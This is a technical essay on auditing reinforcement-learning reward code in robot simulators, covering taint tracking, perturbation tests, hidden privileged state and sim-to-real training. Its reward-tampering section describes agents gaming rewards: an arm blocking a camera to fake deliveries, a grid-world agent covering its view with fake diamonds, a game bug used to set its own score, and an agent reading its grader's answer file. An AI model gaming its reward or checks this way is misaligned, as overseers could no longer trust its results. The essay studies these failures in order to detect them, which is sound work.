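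Some reads don't go through the proxy. If the reward calls a method such as `sim.bin_distance()`, the proxy returns a method that belongs to the real simulator, so the log contains `bin_distance` but not the two positions that the method looks up. The auditor can fix this by putting the logging in the simulator's own class and turning it on only during the reward call. The log also misses reads through an array view that the reward function saved on an earlier step, because those reads involve no attribute lookup. Native functions usually require the real simulator object, and nothing they read from its memory appears in the log.

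The log can also list too much. A reward function might read `sim.time` only to print it, and the log would still include `time`. A single log entry for `qpos` covers all 21 numbers in the robot example, unless the proxy returns a second wrapper that records which of those numbers the program uses.

### Carrying labels with the values

Propagating labels at run time shows which of the reads contributed to the result. *Dynamic Taint Tracking in Managed Runtimes* (Livshits, 2012) describes trackers for languages such as Java and C# that store a label next to each value and combine labels much as a static analysis does. These trackers discard the label on an `if` condition, so they would miss three of the robot arm's five variables.

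Python lets an auditor keep the conditions without analysing the control-flow graph:

1. At the start of the call, wrap each simulator field in an object that holds the value and a label with the field's name.
2. For each array operation, compute the value as usual and give the result the union of the operands' labels. NumPy has hooks, `__array_ufunc__` and `__array_function__`, that let the wrapper do this.
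3. When Python needs to know whether a wrapped value is true, it calls the wrapper's `__bool__` method. Have this method add the label to a set C.
4. When the function returns, report the returned value's label together with C.

On a step with a new delivery, the tracker builds up the read set like this:

| Line | Label of `r` | C |
|---|---|---|
| contact check | `r` does not exist yet | {`contact_flag`} |
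| distance line | {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`} | {`contact_flag`} |
| delivery test | {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`} | {`contact_flag`, `deliveries`, `last_deliveries`} |
| bonus line and return | {`block_pos`, `marker_pos`} | no change |

C never shrinks during a call, so every later term appears to depend on every earlier condition. This approach is coarser than the scope rule, but it handles the roundabout bonus with the variable `missed`, because the tracker records the delivery test whether it passes or fails. It still misses the influence of `contact_flag` on the stored count when an early return skips the update, because that influence appears only in a later call.

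Labels disappear when a value leaves the wrapped objects, usually because `float(x)`, `x.item()` or `math.sqrt(x)` converts it to a plain number. Python requires `float(x)` to return an ordinary float, which can't carry a label. The wrapper can add the label to C just before the conversion. The reward as a whole then keeps the label, but the auditor no longer knows which term it came from.

Native physics code returns unlabelled results, so here too each function needs a hand-written rule. MuJoCo makes these rules easier to write by grouping its derived fields by the parts of the state they depend on. Body positions and the contact list depend on joint positions but not velocities, while contact forces also depend on velocities and motor commands. A rule can therefore give `xpos` the label {`qpos`} and a contact force the label {`qpos`, `qvel`, `ctrl`}, plus any other inputs the model uses.

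GPU kernels, compiled programs that run on a graphics card, cause the same loss because they receive a memory address instead of the Python wrapper. Even a hand-written rule has no effect while the program replays recorded GPU operations without running Python, so the auditor has to turn off replay while tracking.

### Changing one variable and recomputing the reward

The perturbation test looks for a counterexample to noninterference, that is, two states that differ in one variable and give different rewards. In MuJoCo it works as follows:

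1. Save the simulator's state with `mj_getState`. Save variables that exist only in Python, such as the delivery counts, separately.
2. Call `mj_forward` to update the derived fields, then compute the reward.
3. Restore everything that was saved. This includes `last_deliveries`, which the reward function has just overwritten.
4. Change one variable.
5. Call `mj_forward` again, recompute the reward and compare.
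6. Repeat with other variables, other sizes of change and other saved states.

The state to save is MuJoCo's integration state, which contains every input to the physics calculation. ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State* also recommends resetting the random-number generators if a replay has to match exactly. A trial in which step 4 changes nothing is a useful check, because any difference in the reward then means the test failed to restore something.

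A difference between the two rewards proves that the reward depends on the changed variable. A log or a label can't prove this, because both would list `x` for the reward `sim.x - sim.x`, which stays at 0 however the auditor changes `x`. The test needs only the final number, so it also works when the reward passes through native code, plain floats or GPU kernels.

The test takes little compute for a small scene. The robot, block and marker have 21 position numbers and 19 velocity numbers. Trying two changes to each number in each of 1,000 saved states takes 80,000 trials. If each trial takes a tenth of a millisecond, the whole test takes 8 seconds.

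The test can give misleading results if derived fields are out of date. Suppose the gripper is holding the block 0.2 metres from the marker, so the reward is 0.8, and the auditor moves the block 0.3 metres further from the marker:

| What the auditor changes | `contact_flag` | Distance used | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `qpos`, without calling `mj_forward` | true | 0.2 m | 0.8 |
| `qpos`, then calls `mj_forward` | false | 0.5 m | 0 |
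| only `block_pos`, in a snapshot | true | 0.5 m | 0.5 |

In the first row, the engine hasn't recalculated the position or the contact, so the reward wrongly seems not to depend on where the block is. This mistake is easy to make with mujoco-py, the older interface, because according to OpenAI's *API reference* the function that restores a state recalculates the derived fields only as an option. In the second row, the block has left the gripper, so the result mixes the effects of distance and contact. The third row isolates the distance term, but the state is physically impossible because the gripper can't touch a block 0.3 metres away.

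Impossible states still count under the definition of noninterference, but a dependence that appears only in them may never affect training. The auditor should note which differences came from states the simulator could reach. Some changes create impossible states by accident, such as moving the block inside the table or altering one of the four numbers that describe its orientation. If the test also advances time, `mj_step` may reset the whole simulation because a value has become invalid or too large. The auditor would then be comparing the original reward with one from a fresh start.

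The opposite error is to miss a variable that the reward reads because the change is too small to cross a threshold. Raising `max_torque` from 30 to 31 doesn't affect a rule that ends the episode above 50. Lowering `deliveries` from 3 to 2 has no effect either if `last_deliveries` is 3. Gymnasium's Ant limits each contact-force value to between −1 and 1 before using it, so a change from 5 to 6 makes no difference. The auditor can take the constants from the source code and test values on both sides of each one. Changing one variable at a time can also miss variables when a reward is given if either of two sensors is on, because switching one off has no effect while the other stays on.

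Small differences between trials can be numerical artifacts. MuJoCo computes contact forces with an iterative solver that starts from the previous step's accelerations, and according to its documentation, nearby samples can differ because of where the solver started or stopped. Restoring the integration state, which includes those accelerations, gives every trial the same start, but a small tolerance in the comparison is still sensible. If MuJoCo is set to put motionless objects to sleep, restoring the state wakes them, and only a full copy of `data` preserves everything.

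### A contact force that stayed at zero

Two of Gym's standard walking robots show why reading a field is different from responding to it. (Gym was the predecessor of Gymnasium.) Ant and Humanoid both subtract a contact cost from the reward, to discourage the robot from hitting the ground hard. The cost comes from `cfrc_ext`, a MuJoCo field with six numbers for each body part, for the external forces and torques on it. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives the formula for Ant as

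contact cost = 0.0005 × ‖F‖²

where F is the list of contact forces after limiting each number to between −1 and 1, and ‖F‖² is the sum of their squares.

In June 2019, a user reported on GitHub that the last 84 of Ant's 111 observations were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0. These are the `cfrc_ext` values for 14 bodies, one of which is the fixed world. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid. Participants in the GitHub discussion traced it to MuJoCo 2.0 no longer calling `mj_rnePostConstraint`, the function that fills in `cfrc_ext`, by default. The reward code still read `cfrc_ext` and subtracted the cost computed from it, but that cost was always 0.

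Gym's maintainers decided to stay with the older MuJoCo. Some users worried about published results, since one algorithm might beat another under version 2.0 but lose to it under version 1.5. Another user replied that results could still be compared within one version, but not across versions. A proposed code change, *Fix gym rewards by automatically evaluating cfrc_ext*, would have made the field update automatically. According to its description, many people were using MuJoCo 2 with Gym.

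In February 2022, *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported no non-zero contact values in 10 million steps with random actions. A million steps under MuJoCo 1.5 produced values across the whole range from −1 to 1. Running the same script on a different version of the engine showed whether contact forces were rare or never computed, which more sampling under the newer version could not have done.

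Gymnasium's version 4 environments didn't fully solve the problem. Ant left out contact forces unless the user turned them on, and a bug kept Humanoid's contact cost at 0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page. Version 5 fixed that bug and always includes the contact cost in Ant's reward. It also drops the world body's six contact-force values from the observations, because they are always zero even when contact forces are computed correctly.

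An access log or a label would have correctly listed `cfrc_ext` as a read throughout, without revealing the fault. Even a perturbation test could have missed it. If the auditor writes 1.0 into one entry and immediately calls the reward function, the reward falls by 0.0005, so the read appears to work. The fault shows up only when the auditor changes something earlier in the chain, such as how hard the robot's foot presses against the ground, and lets the engine recompute the field, because the cost then stays at 0.

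It takes less work to record the lowest and highest value of each field the reward reads, as JamesKCS's script did for the observations. A constant field may be legitimate, like the position of a fixed bin, but a constant contact force on a walking robot is clearly wrong. The learning curve would have been a poor guide because Ant's contact cost, with 78 numbers limited to ±1, can't exceed 0.039 per step, whereas the robot earns 1 per step for staying healthy.

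### How many steps to track

A run can reveal a read only if it reaches the code that makes it. If a branch runs on a fraction p of steps, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Fraction of steps that reach the branch | Steps tracked | Chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | over 99.99% |

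Steps within an episode aren't independent, so the real chance is often lower. Suppose the branch runs for 50 steps in a row each time the robot gets into a certain position. If the branch runs on 1 step in 10,000 overall, the robot gets into that position about once every 500,000 steps, and 1,000 consecutive steps have only about a 0.2 percent chance of including any of the branch's steps. Tracking a few steps from each of many episodes gives better coverage than tracking one long episode.

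The fraction p also depends on the policy. An untrained arm moves randomly and seldom touches the block, so a log of 1,000 steps may contain only `contact_flag`. Once the policy has learned to deliver blocks, it reaches the bonus in every episode. Training makes the policy more likely to reach branches that give a high reward. If a fault in the code gives a high reward on 1 step in 10,000 at first, a short test will probably miss it, but the trained policy may trigger it all the time.

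The auditor should therefore repeat the tracking on trained policies, ideally at regular points during training. A new name in the list is worth investigating, since the policy may have found a new source of reward. The auditor should also keep the old entries, because a trained policy no longer visits some of the states it visited earlier. For branches that no policy has reached, the auditor can build a suitable state by hand, such as one with the block just above the bin, and start the simulator there.

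### Estimating reads from recorded data

Xu and Chen (2021), in *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments*, describe a method for cases where only a record of past states, actions and rewards is available. They train a group of neural networks to predict the reward and the next state from the current state and action. To estimate how much a state feature contributes to the reward, they replace its values with the average over a small batch of data and measure how much worse the reward prediction becomes. To find which features the actions can affect, they shuffle the actions within each batch and measure how much the predicted next state changes.

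The method gave the expected answer in all seven test environments, which were artificial and had ten features and two actions. In one, the reward was 1 only if the first feature exceeded 4. All seven were far simpler than a physics simulator.

The method measures what a network uses for prediction, which may not be what the reward code reads. When several features are correlated, the network may use only one of them. In the robot example, `qpos` and `xpos` both contain the block's position. A network that learned to use `xpos` would predict just as well after the method averaged out `qpos`, so `qpos` would seem irrelevant even if the reward code read only `qpos`. To address this, Xu and Chen blank out random inputs during training so that the network can't depend on just one of them.

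The method gives false positives when a hidden variable affects both the features and the reward. In an environment that Xu and Chen built this way, it flagged the features because they helped to predict the reward, although changing them would not have affected it. The method can also miss features that rarely matter. Its default rule requires an effect in most batches, which Xu and Chen say is too strict for a feature that matters in only a tenth of states. The robot's delivery bonus would probably fail such a rule early in training. If the auditor can run the reward code, the perturbation test is more reliable.

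### Using static results to make tracking cheaper

Tracking labels through a short Python function takes little compute. Tracking them through a physics engine takes much more, because the tracker has to do extra work for almost every instruction. A static analysis can reduce that work by finding instructions that never handle labelled data or whose results never reach the sink, so the tracker can skip them.

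The savings are limited because a sound static analysis has to allow for runs that hardly ever happen. In *Iodine*, Banerjee, Devecsery and colleagues take a more optimistic approach for C programs. They first observe a set of typical runs and note what never happens, such as a certain block of code running. The static analysis then assumes these things will never happen, so it can rule out more instructions. The tracked program checks each assumption as it runs. If one fails, the program switches to a version based on the sound static analysis and continues from the same point.

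The switch loses no labels because the tracker uses these assumptions only to skip work that would have had no effect up to that point. For example, it can skip tracking an addition if neither number has a label. It doesn't use the assumptions to drop labels from results that it predicts will never reach the sink, because an assumption could later fail, when the label would already be gone.

These are the running times, as multiples of the untracked program's:

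| Programs | Full tracking | With cautious static analysis | With Iodine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and web servers, with realistic security rules | about 7 | 1.37 | 1.09 |
| C programs from a standard set of computing benchmarks | 4.84 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

A physics engine does heavy calculation, so the second row is probably the better guide. The saving also shrinks as more of the data carries labels, and in the server tests only 14 to 23 percent of the possible sources were labelled. Labelling every simulator variable would be close to the worst case, so it makes sense to label only the few the auditor suspects.

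Profiling on an untrained policy would lead Iodine to assume that the robot never delivers a block. The first delivery would break that assumption, which would make tracking slower but not incorrect. However, Iodine follows only explicit flows, so the auditor would have to record conditions such as the delivery test separately.

A static list also shortens the perturbation test, because the auditor can skip every variable that a sound analysis leaves out.

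| | Static analysis | Dynamic tracking |
|---|---|---|
| What the result covers | every run, within the analysis's assumptions | the steps that ran |
| Branches that no run has reached | includes them | misses them |
| Fields with names computed at run time | often can't tell which field | records the actual field |
| Native and GPU code | needs hand-written models | labels need hand-written rules, but the perturbation test doesn't |
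| A read with no effect, such as `sim.x - sim.x` | reports `x` | the log and labels report `x`, and the perturbation test finds no response |
| A field that the engine never fills in, such as `cfrc_ext` | reports an ordinary read | can find the fault from the field's constant value or by perturbing the physics |
| Main cost | checking false reports | slower runs, repeated as the policy changes |

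## Rewards that read state hidden from the policy

HalfCheetah, a standard environment in Gymnasium, trains a flat two-legged robot to run to the right. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the reward for each step is by default

r = (x_after − x_before) / 0.05 − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

Here x is the position of the robot's front tip in metres, 0.05 is the length of a step in seconds, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the six motor commands. The policy observes 17 numbers, and x is not one of them, so the reward reads privileged state.

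This read is deliberate and does no harm. The reward uses only the difference between two positions, so moving from 2.00 to 2.15 metres earns the same 3 points for forward motion as moving from 12.00 to 12.15. The policy also observes the tip's forward velocity, which is nearly the same quantity as this forward reward. According to Gymnasium's documentation, leaving out the position can encourage behaviour that doesn't depend on where the robot is. At 3 metres per second the robot covers 150 metres in a full episode, so a policy that observed x would keep receiving values far outside its early experience.

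A small change to the reward would make the same hidden variable a problem. Suppose the designer wants the robot to stop at 50 metres and penalises forward motion beyond that point. The policy can receive the same 17 numbers at 49 metres as at 51, so it would choose the same action in both places, although it should run at 49 and stop at 51. Both rewards have the same read set, so the auditor has to check how the reward uses the variable as well as whether it reads it.

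### Subtracting what the policy observes

To find the hidden reads, the auditor can do the following:

1. Compute the read set of the reward, and of the termination flag if it matters. Call it R.
2. Run the same analysis with the policy's input as the sink. This gives O, the set of variables the policy observes.
3. Subtract. The hidden reads are R \ O, the variables in R that are not in O.
4. For each hidden read, find out why the reward uses it, whether the policy can work out what it needs from its observations, and whether the variable exists everywhere the program will have to compute the reward.

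For step 2, version 5 of HalfCheetah has a dictionary, `observation_structure`, that describes how the observation is built from `qpos` and `qvel`. The auditor should still trace the policy's final input, because wrappers can add to it. For example, HalfCheetah returns `x_position` in `info` at every step, and a wrapper that copied `info` into the observation would give the policy the x-position that the original observation omits.

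None of the robot arm's five variables appears in the policy's input by name, but they differ a good deal in how much the policy can learn about them and in how easily a real robot could supply them:

| Variable | What the policy's inputs reveal | What could replace it on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| `contact_flag` | often visible in the image | a touch sensor in the gripper |
| `block_pos` | approximate position, unless something hides the block | a camera estimate or motion capture |
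| `marker_pos` | approximate position | one measurement of the bin, if the bin can't move |
| `deliveries` | nothing direct, though a policy with memory could count | a light beam across the bin's opening |
| `last_deliveries` | almost nothing | no sensor needed, because the reward program stores it |

### Why comparing names is not enough

When the policy observes a camera image, subtracting O removes too many variables from the hidden reads. The renderer uses the position of every object it draws, so a label analysis of the image would put `block_pos` in O and remove it from the hidden reads, even for a frame where the gripper covers the block and the image reveals very little about where the block is.

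Comparing names can also be too strict, because a policy with memory can reconstruct variables that no single observation contains. HalfCheetah starts within 0.1 metres of x = 0 by default, so the policy can get a fair estimate of x by multiplying each observed velocity by 0.05 and adding up the results. A policy that acts only on the latest observation can't do this.

A variable x is recoverable from the history h, the sequence of past observations and actions, if some function g gives x = g(h) in every run the policy can produce. The auditor can estimate this by training a network to predict x from recorded histories and measuring its error on held-out episodes. How much the error matters depends on the reward. An error of 2 centimetres hardly affects a reward of 1 minus the distance to the target, but it matters if the reward is given only within 1 centimetre of the target.

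*Reflex* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, trains a predictor of this kind as part of the controller. A teacher policy uses the exact state of a box in simulation. A second network learns to predict the teacher's internal summary of that state from a history of colour and depth images and the camera's motion.

Even a single image can be enough for a policy to observe the state its reward reads. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies on images while the reward used a block's true position. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that those images showed almost the whole workspace with nothing in the way, so the policy could effectively observe the state. Velocity was an exception, because one frame doesn't show motion. In their simplest task, Pinto and colleagues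 avoided this problem by letting the action set the velocity directly.

### Rewards that a blocked camera cannot raise

The main argument for reading hidden state is that the policy can't raise the reward by corrupting a sensor. In a version of the robot arm task where the reward comes from a camera, a vision program searches the image for the block. If the block isn't visible, the program counts it as being in the bin, where the walls would hide it. The arm can therefore get the delivery reward by holding its gripper in front of the lens.

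*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this tampering with the reward function's input. The program still works as written, but the image no longer has its usual relationship to the scene. The paper distinguishes this from tampering with the reward function itself, which means changing the program, its settings or the feedback that trains it. The arm would be tampering with the function if it overwrote the 10-point bonus with 1,000. A partly real example in the paper is a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might use the bug to set its own score.

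To analyse both problems, they use causal influence diagrams. A square node is a decision, a diamond is a reward, and a round node is anything else that can vary. Solid arrows show what can causally affect what, while dotted arrows into a decision show what information is available when the agent makes it. Simplified to their main paths, the two versions of the robot arm look like this:

```text
camera reward:  action → camera's view → image → reward
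state reward:   action → block's position → reward
                action → camera's view → image → next action
                       → block's position → reward
```

In the camera version, a path runs from the action through the camera's view to the reward without passing through another action, so the policy may be able to get reward by blocking the lens. In the state version, the image affects the reward only through what the policy does next. Under the rules for these diagrams, the only incentive to influence the camera is then to make the image more informative, for example by moving the gripper out of the way.

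If the diagram includes every real influence, a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the reward might ignore the variable at the end of it. Similarly, a sound static analysis can rule out a dependence but can only show that one is possible. An auditor can use its results to draw the arrows into the reward.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a small grid world in which an agent gets reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. Stepping on a certain tile places a fake diamond over part of the agent's view, where it stays as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

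They also point out that sharing a camera between the policy and the reward discourages tampering somewhat, because an agent that blocks the camera loses information it may need. If the reward has its own camera, the agent loses nothing by blocking it. A reward that reads a hidden sensor can therefore be easier to corrupt than one that uses the policy's own observations, although both are easier to corrupt than a reward that reads the simulator's true state.

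A reward that has to use sensors can draw on more than the latest image. It can be computed from the whole history, which would include the block being on the table just before the image went dark. It can also be computed from the agent's own running estimate of the state, so that observations matter only by improving the estimate. Everitt and colleagues show that such rewards can avoid input tampering in principle, but the reward function must interpret the estimate correctly, and the observations must at least sometimes reveal progress on the task.

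Reading true state doesn't protect the reward program from modification. It also doesn't stop the arm from pushing the marker to the block, because the simulator would then correctly report a position the designer never intended.

### Training with more information than the policy has

Hidden state can also speed up training. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts how much reward will follow, and the algorithm uses that prediction to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. Only the actor runs on the finished robot, so the critic can use any simulator state, including state hidden from the policy. This is called asymmetric actor-critic training.

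In Pinto and colleagues' main simulated task, a robot arm picks up a block and moves it to a point in the air. The actor receives colour and depth images, and the critic receives the joint and block states. The reward is 1 when the block's true position is close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise. Giving the critic the full state improved performance on a range of simulated tasks. With randomised textures, lighting and camera positions, the policies also worked on a real arm without training on real data.

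Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that extra information in the critic does not change what the actor learns to maximise, as long as the critic also receives the history. Write i for any signal that depends on the hidden state, and Q(h, i, a) for the expected future reward after history h, signal i and action a. The direction in which training adjusts the policy's parameters is

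∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ Q(hₜ, iₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

where J is the expected total reward and γ is the discount. The policy π depends only on h. For a given history and action, the average of Q(h, i, a) over the possible values of i equals Q(h, a), the value without the extra signal, so the average adjustment is the same.

Suppose the same observations fit two equally likely states, one leading to a total reward of 10 and the other to 0. Without the signal, a critic can at best predict 5, which is always off by 5. With it, the critic correctly predicts 10 or 0. Its average prediction is still 5, but the training signal is much less noisy. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state.

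However, the critic can't just replace the history with the state. Two runs may reach the same simulator state while the policy's memory differs, so the policy acts differently afterwards. The state alone then has no single correct value, which biases the policy updates. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that giving the critic both the state and the policy's memory removes the bias. In simulated chases between two quadrotors, this critic learned faster than one that processed the history separately.

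These results apply to the variables the critic reads, not to those the reward reads. A hidden variable in the reward helps define the goal, whereas one in the critic changes how well the algorithm estimates a goal that is already fixed. If the critic for the robot that should stop at 50 metres read x, it would predict the penalty accurately, but the policy would still lack the information it needs to stop there.

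### Missing variables and indistinguishable states

A reward that reads simulator state can be impossible to compute outside the simulator. *Reward Function*, documentation for the ROAR driving project, describes a reward for distance covered along a list of waypoints and notes that waypoints and location tracking are usually available only in a simulator. The same problem arises without physical hardware in *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for learned models that generate video of a robot's surroundings. The simulator's success test uses object positions, but a generated video contains only pixels. The benchmark therefore trains policies with substitute rewards, such as the similarity between a predicted image and an image of the goal, and scores them with the simulator's test.

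A policy often doesn't need rewards once it has finished learning. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) identifies an exception in policies that pursue several objectives and take the rewards collected so far as an input. These policies need rewards for as long as they run. A robot whose rewards are measured with motion capture or thermal cameras would have to keep that equipment after training, and a policy would have no rewards on a real robot if they were computed from a simulator's internal variables.

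Their numerical example also shows how a hidden value can change which policy is best. A policy collects two totals and its final score is the smaller one. It has two options:

| First choice | What follows | Average score if it observes the totals | Average score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | 4 points go to one total at random, then the policy adds 4 to a total of its choice | 4 | 2 |
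| play safe | both totals end at 3 | 3 | 3 |

A policy that observes the totals should gamble and then add to whichever one is empty. A policy that can't observe them would pick the wrong total half the time after gambling and score 0, so it should play safe. A model that estimates the missing reward doesn't make the gamble worthwhile, because it can only predict the average, 2 points for each total. Vamplew and Foale recommend training the policy on the estimated rewards from the start if the true ones will be missing later.

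The same difficulty affects teacher–student training, where a policy that can access hidden state teaches one that can't. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that exact imitation may be impossible if the teacher relies on a fact that the student can't infer from its history. The student then needs either another sensor or a response that works reasonably well whatever the hidden value is. In the table, a student that copied the teacher's first choice would average 2 points instead of 3.

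### A reward that gives away the hidden value

If a policy receives the previous reward as an input, that reward can also leak hidden values to it. Everitt and colleagues include past rewards among the policy's inputs when the reward function is unknown, because those rewards provide information about the function.

The distance reward gives away a great deal. Suppose a gripper moves in a plane towards a target that the policy can't observe, and the reward is 1 minus the distance in metres. The policy knows the gripper's position from the joint angles, and it receives these rewards:

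| Gripper position | Reward | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each distance places the target (x, y) on a circle around the gripper:

x² + y² = 0.25
(x − 0.3)² + y² = 0.16
x² + (y − 0.4)² = 0.09

Three steps are enough to locate the target exactly. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6x − 0.09 = 0.09, so x = 0.3. Subtracting the third from the first gives 0.8y − 0.16 = 0.16, so y = 0.4.

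The first two positions alone would leave two candidates for the target, (0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.4). A third position on the same line would be equally far from both, so the third must lie off that line. Noise does little to hide the target, since an error of up to a centimetre in each distance shifts the calculated target by at most 3 centimetres in x and 2 in y.

A neural network would only need to learn how to move in response to changes in the reward, without solving these equations explicitly, and training would favour that. The policy might then perform well in simulation and fail on a robot that supplies no reward. To catch this, the auditor should include the previous reward in step 2 of the procedure. The policy's input then carries the labels of the whole read set, including `target_pos`, even though that variable never appears in the observation code. A more direct leak of the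 same sort occurs when a software agent can open the answer file its grader uses.

Removing the reward from the policy's input closes this route, but a fixed hidden value can still reach the policy through training. If the target is in the same place in every episode, the learning algorithm can encode its location in the policy's parameters. Moving the target at random between episodes prevents this.

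### What recent robotics projects do about the reward

Many projects compute the reward only in simulation, so the real robot never has to compute it. *Echo* (2026) defines its reward on the full simulator state and gives the deployed policy only camera images and other sensor readings. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), expert policies with access to hidden state learn to handle objects. They are rewarded for bringing the hands close to the object and moving it correctly. A student policy with a depth camera learns from the experts and then continues training with reinforcement learning, still in simulation.

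The usual safeguard is to decide, variable by variable, what the policy may observe. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) gives the actor only quantities the robot can measure, such as joint angles and the direction of gravity. The critic also receives measures of balance from the simulator. A real robot could in principle estimate its centre of mass, but errors build up quickly during a fall, and it is unclear which contacts the estimate should rely on.

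*Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) limits the hidden reward's influence by passing only a world model from teacher to student. The teacher learns this model of how the world behaves while learning to drive from a detailed reward based on simulator state. The student doesn't receive the teacher's actions or value estimates, and it learns to drive from a simple reward for completing the task. The hidden variables still influence what the model is good at predicting, but they aren't part of the student's reward.

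Anyone who continues training on a real robot must decide what the reward will read. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three robots. One of them, a race car, is rewarded for reducing its distance to a parking spot. The policy observes the car's position and velocity, so the distance term reads little that is hidden. The reward also penalises changes in the motor commands, which requires the previous action. That action isn't in the listed observation, but the control program can easily store it.

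Their robot arm is harder to judge. It has to pick up a cube, and its policy receives a small greyscale image, the gripper's position and how far the gripper is open. The reward tracks progress in approaching, lifting and moving the cube, so it needs the cube's position, but the paper doesn't explain how the real set-up measures this. After about ten minutes of training on the real arm, the policy succeeded almost every time. This suggests that the reward was good enough, but it doesn't show whether the policy could have exploited it.

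In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace the hidden variables with estimates. Their simulator defines the reward for laboratory tasks, such as loading a tube into a centrifuge, from contact, alignment and insertion. They train a network to predict these events and the robot's progress from images, using simulated recordings and a small number of labelled real ones. On the real robot, a program turns the predictions into rewards. It rewards each event only once, in the right order, and only after the network has predicted it with more than 70 percent confidence in two consecutive observations.

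The robot succeeded in 98 percent of the last ten attempts, averaged over five tasks. Without a policy pretrained in simulation, the figure was 92 percent, compared with 44 percent for a similar method that rewarded only the final outcome. The estimated reward clearly helped, but Sun and colleagues tested the network's accuracy only on recordings of successful attempts, where it scored 99.3 percent on a combined measure of missed and false events. Recordings of failed attempts and blocked views would be a more relevant test, because a policy in training fails often and is rewarded for producing images that the network mistakes for success.

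People can also supply the reward. *SpikeATac* (2025) fine-tunes a robot hand with sensitive touch sensors. Human annotators label the hand's real-world attempts, so the project doesn't need a complicated system for estimating the state.

*Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025), which presents a method for controlling physical systems from partial measurements, found that training became unstable when the reward was computed from the true state while the critic used an estimated state. The method therefore uses the estimated state for both.

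### Whether to keep, estimate or remove a hidden read

The choice depends mostly on whether the variable exists wherever the reward must be computed. Every row of the table except the last assumes that the policy can recover what it needs from its observations.

| Where the policy will be trained or scored | Does the variable exist there? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| in the simulator only | yes | keep |
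| in the simulator, then used on a real robot without further training or automatic scoring | yes, during training | keep |
| the same, but the policy takes past rewards as an input | not on the robot | remove the reward from the input, or train on an estimated reward from the start |
| on a real robot with a suitable sensor | as a measurement | estimate from the sensor, and check whether the policy can block or fool it |
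| on a real robot where only images show the variable | no | estimate from images, and test the estimate on failed attempts |
| on a real robot where nothing reveals the variable | no | remove, or have people label the attempts |
| in a learned model that generates video | no | estimate from the video for training, and keep the simulator's own test for scoring |
| anywhere, if the right action depends on a value the policy can't recover | either | remove, or give the policy a sensor for it |

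## Rewards that read what the policy can change

The other half of the audit runs in the opposite direction. The auditor starts at the action, works forward through the simulator's `step` function and lists every variable the action can influence. The policy can affect its reward only through variables that are both on this list and in the read set. For the robot arm, suppose that `step` looks like this and that the training program calls `reward(sim)` straight after it:

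```python
def step(sim, action):
    sim.set_motors(action)
    sim.run_physics(time_steps=20)
    inside = sim.bin_contains(sim.block_pos)
    if inside and not sim.was_inside:
        sim.deliveries += 1
    sim.was_inside = inside
    sim.step_count += 1
```

The rules for labels stay the same, but the source is now the action:

1. Give the action the label `action` and every simulator variable an empty label.
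2. Propagate labels through `step`, using the rules for both assignments and branches, and then through the reward function, because it writes to `last_deliveries`.
3. Repeat step 2, starting from the labels it left behind, until no label changes.
4. Call the set of labelled variables W and intersect it with the read set R.

A write through a second name for the same memory counts as well, so the tool needs to know about aliases.

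### Almost everything carries the label

In the robot example, the label spreads like this:

| Moment | Variables that gain the label |
|---|---|
| `set_motors` returns | the motor commands |
| end of physics time step 1 | the arm's joint speeds and angles |
| end of physics time step 2 | the speeds, positions and orientations of the block and the marker, and `contact_flag` |
| end of `step` | `deliveries` and `was_inside` |
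| end of the reward call | `last_deliveries` |

At the start of the second time step, the physics engine checks whether the arm touches any other object. The result depends on the joint angles and determines whether the block receives a force. Because the engine branches on this result, the block's position gets the label even if the arm is nowhere near the block. A time step lasts 2 milliseconds, so all 40 of the scene's position and velocity numbers carry the label after 4 milliseconds. `step_count` and the position of a bin that can't move stay unlabeled.

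R ∩ W therefore contains all five variables in the read set, which tells the auditor nothing new. An empty intersection would be worse, because no policy could learn from such a reward. If actions affect neither the present reward nor later ones, the expected future reward is the same number q for every action a. The average adjustment to the policy's parameters after history h is then

Σₐ π(a | h) · q · ∇ log π(a | h) = q ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = q ∇1 = 0

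because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1.

Security researchers met the same problem with secret data. A password checker has to reveal something about the password, since a failed log-in shows that the guess was wrong. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that noninterference rejects such programs, along with one that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries. They call noninterference over-restrictive for any program that releases information on purpose.

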